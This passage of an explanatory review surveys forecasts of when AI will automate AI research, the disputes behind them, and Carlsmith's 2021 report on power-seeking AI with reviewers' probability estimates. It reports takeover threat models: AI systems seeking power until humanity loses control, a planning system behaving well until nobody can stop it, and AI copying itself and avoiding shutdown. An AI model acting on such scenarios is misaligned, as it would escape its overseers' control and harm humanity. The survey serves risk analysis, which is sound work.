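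The ratio also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. One could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and progress was otherwise normal.

The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the increase. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

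If that is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they used to provide half of all progress, for example, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
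2. Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the figure must be higher still. Cotra suggests about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, but she says her figure could easily be much higher or lower.

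Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This surprised them, because in August even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They revised the forecast by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure, and the median date for an SAR became February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

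The February date deserves little weight because it comes from the few runs that matched the present, in a model that gave the present a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why the model was wrong when they published. The simpler extrapolations do not have this problem, but they assume that unusually fast progress, which has lasted about a year, will continue.

### Disputes over the model and the evidence

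The writer titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. The authors accepted several points and paid titotal $500. They agreed that a graph they had promoted on social media did not show a typical run of the model, and that their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, did not fit their forecast for time horizons. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating time horizons, about the difference between public and internal models.

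Their reply did not fix the main weakness of an accelerating curve, which is that the date it predicts barely depends on the data. Suppose the 80% horizon in April 2026 had been one minute instead of 1.5 hours. With steady doubling every four months, the horizon would reach a work-year more than two years later. If each doubling were 10% quicker than the last, the delay would be only about seven months. The December model kept acceleration as its default but let users switch it off, which moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubles every four months. The change to coding uplift in August addressed the weakness better, since acceleration matters much less there.

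But uplift figures come largely from people's estimates of their own productivity. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues answer that a constant bias would distort the level of uplift but not its trend, and reported uplift has risen steeply. This is right if the bias is constant, but staff may well have become more inclined to exaggerate as the models became more impressive.

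METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic draws on more than such surveys, but outsiders cannot check most of the case for it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration mostly to AI. Anthropic says it removed information that could help other developers. METR took no payment for the work and could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, which gives readers some protection. But METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement that readers have to take on trust, and the 1.7 figure depends on it.

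Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complicated work, as Lorica notes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This result is compatible with METR's estimate. A company can double its pace if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people decide what to try. But an SAR also has to decide what to try, and in the median simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research give this some support. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, but only on problems with checkable answers.

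Mowshowitz thinks the recent revisions go in the right direction but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because past measurements are noisy and a small change in the assumed acceleration can move the date a long way.

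## Why do informed forecasters still disagree?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic led many forecasters to bring their dates forward, but their forecasts did not converge. The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz both read the assessment, but only the AI Futures Project thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. Different definitions can't explain this disagreement, because both were forecasting the same event.

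Sarma and colleagues report that this is common. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This is a judgement from a review of published work, not a measurement, and language models drafted most of the review's text. But it is what one would expect if people start from different assumptions. By Bayes' rule,

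odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will soon set off a runaway loop in AI research, and another gives 60%. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if the loop is coming as if it is not. The first forecaster's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. The second's rise from 6:4 to 18:4, or 82%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 57.

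Sarma and colleagues trace most of the real disagreement to three disputes: whether present methods can produce human-level ability, how quickly AI would improve once it does AI research, and how soon the economy would change.

### Are present methods enough?

Forecasters who think current methods can produce human-level AI rely mainly on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add computing power and data. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and nobody has a principled reason to expect them to fail at a particular scale. The same models are also competent in coding, mathematics and medicine, which suggests they are learning something general. On this view, developers need only continue their current approach, with better training techniques, artificial training data and tools for the model to use.

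Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that models which generate text word by word can't reach human level because they have no model of the world and can't plan. He proposes a different design that learns abstract representations by observation. Developers may also run out of good text written by people, by one estimate between 2026 and 2032. The most serious objection to present methods is that AI built with them may be unable to invent their replacement, in which case people would have to make the breakthrough.

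Someone can reject present methods and still expect human-level AI fairly soon, as LeCun does. In 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", although he thought it could take much longer.

Both camps expect test scores to keep rising, so higher scores do little to show which camp is right. Apparent leaps in ability can result from how researchers mark the answers. If a problem has ten steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 97% it solves 74%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a jump on a test that gives no partial credit. This is a reason to doubt claims of sudden leaps, but steady progress can still lead to human-level AI.

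Sarma and colleagues also cite research from 2024 on inconsistent multistep reasoning, but that is weak evidence now, after two more years of rapid progress on problems with checkable answers. The better objection today is about learning on the job. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

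Yet Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because he considered what AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked implied for AI research. He thinks AI as good as the best human researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that it would then produce a great deal of progress in a single year. On this view, the weaknesses of present models hardly affect the date, because AIs doing research will soon fix them.

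An older debate at Epoch AI was about a similar question. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed about whether agency, the ability to pursue goals competently over time, is much harder to achieve than specialised skill. AI had acquired skills very unevenly, and each could reconcile that with his own view.

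### What could limit a feedback loop?

The fastest scenarios depend on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without new chips or data centres. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, takes this possibility very seriously. He estimates that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

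Critics reply that researchers also need experiments, and experiments need computing power. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much research labour, L, but its computing power for experiments, K, stays the same. If the two can stand in for each other fairly well, research output might be

R = √(L × K)

which rises tenfold. If they are much poorer substitutes, output might be closer to

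R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

and it does not even double. Both formulas give the same answer when labour and computing power grow together, as they have for most of the history of AI. Past data therefore tell forecasters little about which formula to use.

In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss a more specific version of the problem, which is that some of the most important advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, only show a benefit at large scale. An automated researcher with a small budget for each experiment might test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it. Tillman also doubts one estimate of how efficient AI could eventually become. Davidson doesn't think a shortage of data, another possible limit, would stop the loop.

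Making and shipping hardware is slower still. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026), whose company ships a device about as complex as a mobile phone, describes suppliers sending the wrong part and chips warping in the oven. A boat from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, and greater intelligence does not speed up the boat. These delays are a strong argument against a sudden transformation of industry, but they have less force against a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can work with the chips its company already owns. They would slow AI research mainly if experiments are the bottleneck, because the company would then have to wait for more chips.

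Sarma and colleagues add that automation might only maintain the present pace. They also describe the view that constraints on hardware, data or theory could leave a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence. Someone with this view could accept the AI Futures Project's date for an SAR but reject almost everything the project expects to happen afterwards.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

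Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions in late November 2026. According to their host's summary in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives around 20%.

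In the transcript Erdil gives a slightly lower figure, 10–20% over the next three years. The event he has in mind is AI becoming so much better at research that, with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data, it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in this, and calls it the main difference between himself and both Kokotajlo and Christiano.

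Kokotajlo's argument has several steps. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he allows that it could take until 2028 or 2029. Progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Faster progress will quickly remove the remaining weaknesses, including the large amount of data AI needs in order to learn. In outline,

P(explosion) = P(AI research automated in time) × P(large acceleration, if automated)

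Neither man put a number on each factor, but they could agree on the first and still disagree overall. For example, if both gave automation a 75% chance, Kokotajlo would reach 53% by giving the acceleration a 70% chance, and Erdil would reach 15% by giving it 20%.

Their dates look much further apart than their probabilities. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, although someone who gives superhuman AI better than even odds before 2029 would probably expect full automation soon afterwards. Consider two forecasters who give an explosion before 2029 a 55% and a 20% chance. If it doesn't happen, both expect full automation to have a 4% chance of arriving in each later year. For the second forecaster, the probability n years after the start of 2029 is

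F(n) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.96ⁿ

and it reaches 50% in the middle of 2040. The first forecaster passed 50% before 2029. A disagreement of 35 percentage points about one mechanism has moved the median by more than 11 years, even though they agree about everything else.

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference in probability is not huge, and that either figure is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

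For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, according to Patel. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions are a poor test of the disagreement, because Kokotajlo would presumably expect such abilities too. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, that would count only moderately against Kokotajlo, since he allows for a delay of a year or two.

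Erdil has also changed his mind considerably. Patel titled the opening section of an earlier interview with him "AGI will take another 3 decades". Even allowing for different definitions, his newer date of 2040 is much sooner. Forecasters can respond to evidence and still disagree, since two people can both move their dates a long way and remain far apart.

### How soon would the economy change?

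Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Sarma and colleagues use it to represent economic sceptics, who may expect very capable AI soon but think it will take decades to transform the economy. Firms need time to reorganise, regulators need time to approve new uses, somebody has to build the robots and factories, and workers and voters may resist. The essay compares the adoption of AI to the slow electrification of American factories.

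The opposing view is that adoption of human-level AI would not depend on people working out how to use it. The AI could adapt to each organisation, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job, and competition would force reluctant firms to adopt it. If this is right, electricity is a poor guide, because electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. But this view assumes that managers would give the AI enough authority to make the changes, and that regulators would let them.

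The available studies do not decide between the two:

- Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, and substantially worse work on tasks outside them.
- In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.
- Researchers in Denmark found almost no effect on the labour market as a whole up to early 2024.

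All three concern systems far weaker than today's. More fundamentally, both sides can explain a lack of large effects. Those who expect slow change see the beginning of a long adjustment. Those who expect fast change reply that even technologies that eventually transformed the economy did little at first, and that today's figures are no guide to systems that could manage their own adoption. The evidence is about as likely on either view, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's mind.

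### Measuring where people disagree

Researchers have twice tried to find out which beliefs separate forecasters. In one attempt, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), 11 people worried about AI worked with 11 sceptics for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

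The participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. They read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their estimates changed for reasons unrelated to the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement.

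One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The mathematics of expected change helps explain why the figure is so small. Let q be the probability that the answer is yes. Let C₁ and C₀ be the concerned group's estimate of the risk after a yes and after a no, and let S₁ and S₀ be the sceptics'. If both groups agree on q, the gap they should expect afterwards is

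q(C₁ − S₁) + (1 − q)(C₀ − S₀) = C − S

which is the gap they have now. The two sides are equal because a consistent person's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they might hold later. A question can therefore narrow the expected gap only if the groups expect different answers, and on many questions about 2030 they may not have differed enough. A surprising answer could still bring them much closer.

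Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

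These answers suggest that the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the numbers cannot represent experts in general, and someone may still find a better crux. But the project shows that a very large disagreement can remain almost unchanged after weeks of careful discussion.

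### The economists' disagreement

Karger and colleagues took a statistical approach to the forecasts of US growth in their survey of economists. They wanted to test a claim by Tom Cunningham, that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will progress. If Y is growth and S is the scenario for AI progress, the law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

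The first term measures how much growth varies within a scenario, and the second measures how much average growth differs between scenarios. Karger and colleagues then split each term into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement among economists.

| Source of variance | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Differences between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
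| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Differences between economists about the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth contributes about 50 times as much variance as their disagreement about which level will arrive. Both contribute much less than the uncertainty that individual economists expressed. But for the share of adults in the workforce in 2050, disagreement about the effect of a given level of AI accounts for nearly 40% of the variance.

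The result is partly a consequence of the economists' modest growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. They expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in that scenario, so the difference in probability changes expected growth by just

(0.20 − 0.067) × 1 ≈ 0.13 percentage points

If this group had expected rapid AI progress to raise growth by 20 points, the same disagreement about AI would have changed expected growth by 2.7 points. The decomposition is therefore good evidence about the group's growth forecasts, but it doesn't show that disagreements about AI progress are small.

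Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists might have imagined quite different machines for the same scenario, because each scenario combined abilities such as coding, research and robotics. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. The written explanations suggest this was a minor problem, since those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by imagining better cognitive abilities and worse robots. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept the growth forecasts close to past rates.

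### Who makes the forecasts

If starting points matter this much, so does how people come to join each group of forecasters. AI safety attracts people who expect human-level AI soon, but the other groups are selected too. Superforecasters earn the title on short-range questions, where assuming that little will change is usually right, and they may carry that habit over to AI. Economists learn from past technologies that took decades to spread. None of these groups is a neutral sample of informed people, so an average across them depends on how many people a researcher invites from each.

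The people who answer a survey also differ from those invited. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists who study AI made up 22% of those invited but 35% of the final sample. Very well-known economists made up 11% of those invited but two of the 69 who took part (about 3%). Reweighting the answers by experience and region would not fully correct for participants' greater interest in AI.

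Selection can also reinforce itself, because people learn from those around them. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen something important. But it also means ten forecasters from the same circle may have much less than ten times the evidence of one.

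### Evidence inside companies

The most useful evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is in companies' internal records, such as productivity figures and code change logs. Sarma and colleagues note that these records are proprietary, and that much of what outsiders know comes from researchers whose employers benefit from the impression of rapid progress. Forethought also notes that AI companies hold the data that would settle the argument over a software explosion, and discusses the case for making that data public.

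Outsiders must therefore decide how far to trust what companies choose to disclose. Mowshowitz complains that forecasters should not have needed METR's visit to Anthropic, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. Forecasters who had dismissed those statements as marketing had a reasonable excuse, but those who had believed them learned little from METR. The two groups differed more in how much they trusted the statements than in what information they had.

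Employees of AI companies may judge the technology by the work it does best, while everyone else judges it by work it does badly. One reader, for example, told Patel that he uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Both could be right if AI is much better at research with checkable results than at the reader's job.

Better access to companies' internal data would not remove the disagreement. Erdil works for a leading AI developer and Kokotajlo does not, yet Erdil gives an explosion a much lower probability. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could share this data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. This should help settle how much AI speeds up research, but it would help much less with the dispute over economic change, which may stay open until far more capable systems are in use.

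## What did Carlsmith's 2021 report assume about timing, and where did its reviewers disagree?

Disagreements about when AI will arrive affect estimates of its risk, because a dangerous system can't do harm until someone can build it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His calculation started with the chance that the relevant systems would be feasible by then. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Davidson had just studied timelines, but in his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described the report's views as personal and unstable.

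Open Philanthropy then asked outside reviewers for their own probability at each step. Twelve agreed to make their answers public, so anyone can calculate how much of their disagreement about risk comes from timing.

### The six premises

All of Carlsmith's premises concern the period up to 2070. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, the capable, planning and strategically aware AI described at the start. (65%)
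2. There will be strong incentives to build them. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. (40%)
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. (65%)
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
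6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. (95%)

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by an AI that doesn't meet his definition of an APS system. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

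Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. His argument doesn't depend on a deadline, and a later one would raise the total probability of catastrophe.

### What the first premise requires

The first premise is about whether people could build and afford an APS system, so it could be true even if nobody builds one. The second premise is about whether anyone would want to build one.

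To count as strategically aware, a system needs a model of the world good enough to answer questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as a planner but has no model of anything beyond the board. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar for capability low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. But he said he preferred a much more demanding threshold, close to HLMI, of machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than workers. Two reviewers who agree about the future of AI could therefore give different probabilities for the first premise.

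Carlsmith said his 65% came mainly from his own judgement, and he listed a few forecasts alongside it:

- Cotra's model gave transformative AI a chance of more than 65% by 2070.
- In April 2021, Metaculus gave a 54% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040, and a median of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI.
- The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a chance of more than 30% or more than 50% by 2066, depending on how the survey put the question. For full automation of labour they gave 3% or 10%.

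None of these forecasts is about APS systems. Transformative AI could arrive later than APS systems, because it has to change the world, or earlier, because it doesn't have to be able to plan. Carlsmith gave little weight to the survey because its answers were inconsistent. He also referred readers to Davidson's report, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. His 65% estimate is close to Cotra's and well above the lowest forecasts he cited. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought anything below about 10% would be "weirdly confident".

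### The reviewers' numbers

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the responses. Most reviewers answered the same questionnaire, but not all at the same time. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, so both had the chance to see more progress in AI than the earlier reviewers had. The table is sorted by the timing premise.

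| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Main objection, apart from timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | Learning to build APS systems probably means learning to understand their goals |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | Society could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | Developers may find it easy to select against power-seeking |
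| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | Very damaging failures are less likely than Carlsmith thinks |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | – |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | The report should ask how humanity reaches safety, not only how it avoids disaster |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | The report treats decisions to deploy AI as too rational |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | The balance of power between safe and unsafe AI needs more attention |
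| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | The report gives too little reason to expect power-seeking |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | There may be no useful warnings, and society would respond badly |
| Nate Soares | 85% | Over 77% | Society would fail even if the technical problem were not very hard |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | Warnings and feedback would prevent very damaging failures |
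| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | Under 0.001% | The report neglects links with human misuse of AI |

The last timing figure is doubtful, because the computer scientist may have meant 0.99%. Without it, the estimates still range from Wallace's 10% to the engineer's 90%.

The reviewers who expected APS systems soonest did not all give high estimates of the risk. Kokotajlo and Soares are the two most pessimistic people in the table, but the engineer and the computer scientist gave the timing premise even higher probabilities and put the risk below Carlsmith's estimate.

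### Why some expected APS systems later

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave APS systems a much lower probability than human-level AI in general. He thought strategic awareness would be the hardest part, because he expected planning far ahead in the real world to be much harder than matching people at language. If so, very capable AI would exist for a good while before APS systems did. Carlsmith agreed that the planning would have to be quite sophisticated, but replied that he was already forecasting something more advanced than a human-level language model. So they seem to have had similar systems in mind but to have disagreed about how hard these would be to build.

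Garfinkel, in a questionnaire also titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put the premise at 30% and gave no reason. His other comments suggest that he took the premise to mean the full automation of important areas of human activity, to the point where designing and making new technology might need no human labour. He pointed out that thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, so a system that automates engineering would have to replace a whole network of people and software. Anyone imagining such a system will naturally expect it to arrive later than a single brilliant artificial scientist.

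Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave the lowest figure. He suspected that knowing how to make APS systems is closely tied to understanding their goals and motivations, and he doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. His view is consistent with a late date, since it implies that developers must first understand minds much better. It also implies that the systems would be safer once they exist, and Wallace gave the third premise 30%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

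### Why others expected them sooner

Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2030. He imagined increasing the computing power used for training by a factor of a trillion (10¹²), and thought that simply extending the trends in AI performance that far would produce very impressive systems. New abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, had also appeared as models grew, and he expected more of them.

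Kokotajlo argued that anyone who gives an 80% chance that a trillionfold increase would be enough should give at least 40% to a millionfold increase. A forecaster who gives much less is claiming to know that one outlandish amount of computing power would almost certainly fail and another would probably succeed. Carlsmith accepted something close to this for a person who starts from 80%. But he gave only 65% to the trillionfold increase and 25% to the millionfold one, which worked out at about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%.

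Kokotajlo argued that this method would not have predicted imminent AI in earlier decades. Before 2010, he said, nobody had such trends to extend, and developers could have expected computing power for training to grow by a factor of only 10 to 100 per decade. By 2021 he expected a factor of 100,000 or more. His argument deals with the distant past but leaves open whether good test scores would turn into real ability, which was the main disagreement by the end of the exchange. Both men expected the trends to continue for a while, but they disagreed about whether a model that predicts text as well as a person, and beats people at multiple-choice tests, would be close to an APS system.

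Kokotajlo thought the difference between 20% and 50% hardly mattered for decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could, particularly to someone who believes the risk is much higher if APS systems arrive early.

Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave the timing premise 85% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Unlike the AI Futures Project's later forecasts, his view did not rely strongly on AI speeding up its own development. He also set a lower bar for planning than he thought Carlsmith did. He thought any AI able to design a complicated machine that works in the real world must already be directing its thought towards consequences, which he counted as planning. He therefore saw planning as part of the capability, whereas Aschenbrenner saw planning with strategic awareness as a late and difficult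 addition to a capable system. This disagreement probably explains a good part of the gap between 25% and 85%, and forecasts of AI's general progress are little help in resolving it.

### How much of the spread does timing explain?

Dividing the product of a reviewer's premises by the timing premise gives the risk that the reviewer's other answers imply if APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070. For Aschenbrenner this is

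(0.25 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50) / 0.25 ≈ 2.1%

The next table does the same for everyone who gave enough numbers. Wallace left out the sixth premise, which is equivalent to giving it a probability of 100%. Soares combined the last five premises into two and gave each a probability of 95%.

| Reviewer | Product of the premises | Product if timing is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 77% | 90% |
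| Kokotajlo | 44% | 57% |
| Lifland | 30% | 46% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 17% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 15% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Anonymous engineer | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

If everyone were certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, the highest risk estimate would still be about three million times the lowest, mostly because Thorstad's estimate is so low. Without his, the highest estimate is Soares's and the lowest is Garfinkel's. Soares's is about 190 times Garfinkel's with their own timing probabilities, and about 67 times if both treat feasibility by 2070 as certain.

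These comparisons use only the extremes. The premises' probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the variance of the logarithm of the product splits into a part due to timing and a part due to everything else. For the ten reviewers other than Thorstad and the computer scientist, timing accounts for about a quarter of the variance. With Thorstad included, the share falls below 2%. Open Philanthropy approached these twelve people rather than sampling at random, so the exact shares mean little, but timing is clearly the smaller part of this disagreement.

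Wallace is the exception. His overall estimate is less than half of Carlsmith's, but without the timing premise it would be more than twice Carlsmith's. His 2% therefore makes him seem more confident that APS systems would be safe than he is. Aschenbrenner is more typical. He gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises, but the product of all his estimates is about ten times lower. His later timeline lowers it by a factor of 2.6, and his answers to the last two premises lower it by a further factor of 3.8.

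The division assumes that a reviewer's other answers would stay the same if APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070, which is unlikely for some reviewers. Aschenbrenner was optimistic partly because he expected people to have years of experience with simpler AI, and tools built from it, before they had to deal with APS systems. Soares attributed most of humanity's chance of survival to having more time than he expected, and said he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Timing therefore also affects risk indirectly, through the later premises, and the table can't measure that effect.

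### Carlsmith's revision

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. A shorter timeline alone could not account for that increase. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, his other numbers would give only 7.9%. With timing still at 65%, the combined probability of the other five premises would have to nearly double, from 7.9% to more than 15%.

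Carlsmith also allowed an extra percentage point or two for other scenarios, which makes the result slightly less clear-cut. If this allowance grew in proportion, certainty about timing would bring the total to between 9% and 11%. But to reach that total through timing alone, he would have had to go from 65% to near certainty in about a year. He almost certainly became more pessimistic about some later premise as well, though he doesn't specify which in the note.

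### The larger disagreements

Most of the spread comes from the third, fourth and fifth premises. Aschenbrenner objected mainly to the fifth, arguing that competition already restrains powerful agents whose aims differ from other people's, such as Amazon or the Chinese government, and that other AI systems would help people restrain a misbehaving one. Carlsmith replied that many AI systems could hold one another in check while humans lost power to all of them, just as chimpanzees have very little control over their future even though no single human rules the world.

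Garfinkel gave the third premise only 15% and called it the most important point of disagreement. He argued that some failures come naturally to a technology and others don't. For example, an ordinary mistake can make a plane crash, but it won't make a pair of trousers explode. He thought a system learning by trial and error would probably make clumsy attempts to seize power before it made competent ones, and its developers would notice and train them away. He was less sure about systems that plan, since they could work out internally how to seize power. Carlsmith added that a planning system might also learn to behave well until nobody could stop it. He conceded that this was a fairly specific story, but said he would feel much better about AI if he knew it would never happen.

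Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. He wanted a positive argument for the claim that AI with almost any goal will find power useful and so seek it. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim mathematically, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* later set out five challenges to these proofs. The claim could still be true even if the proofs fail, so their failure alone doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%.

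### The superforecasters' reviews

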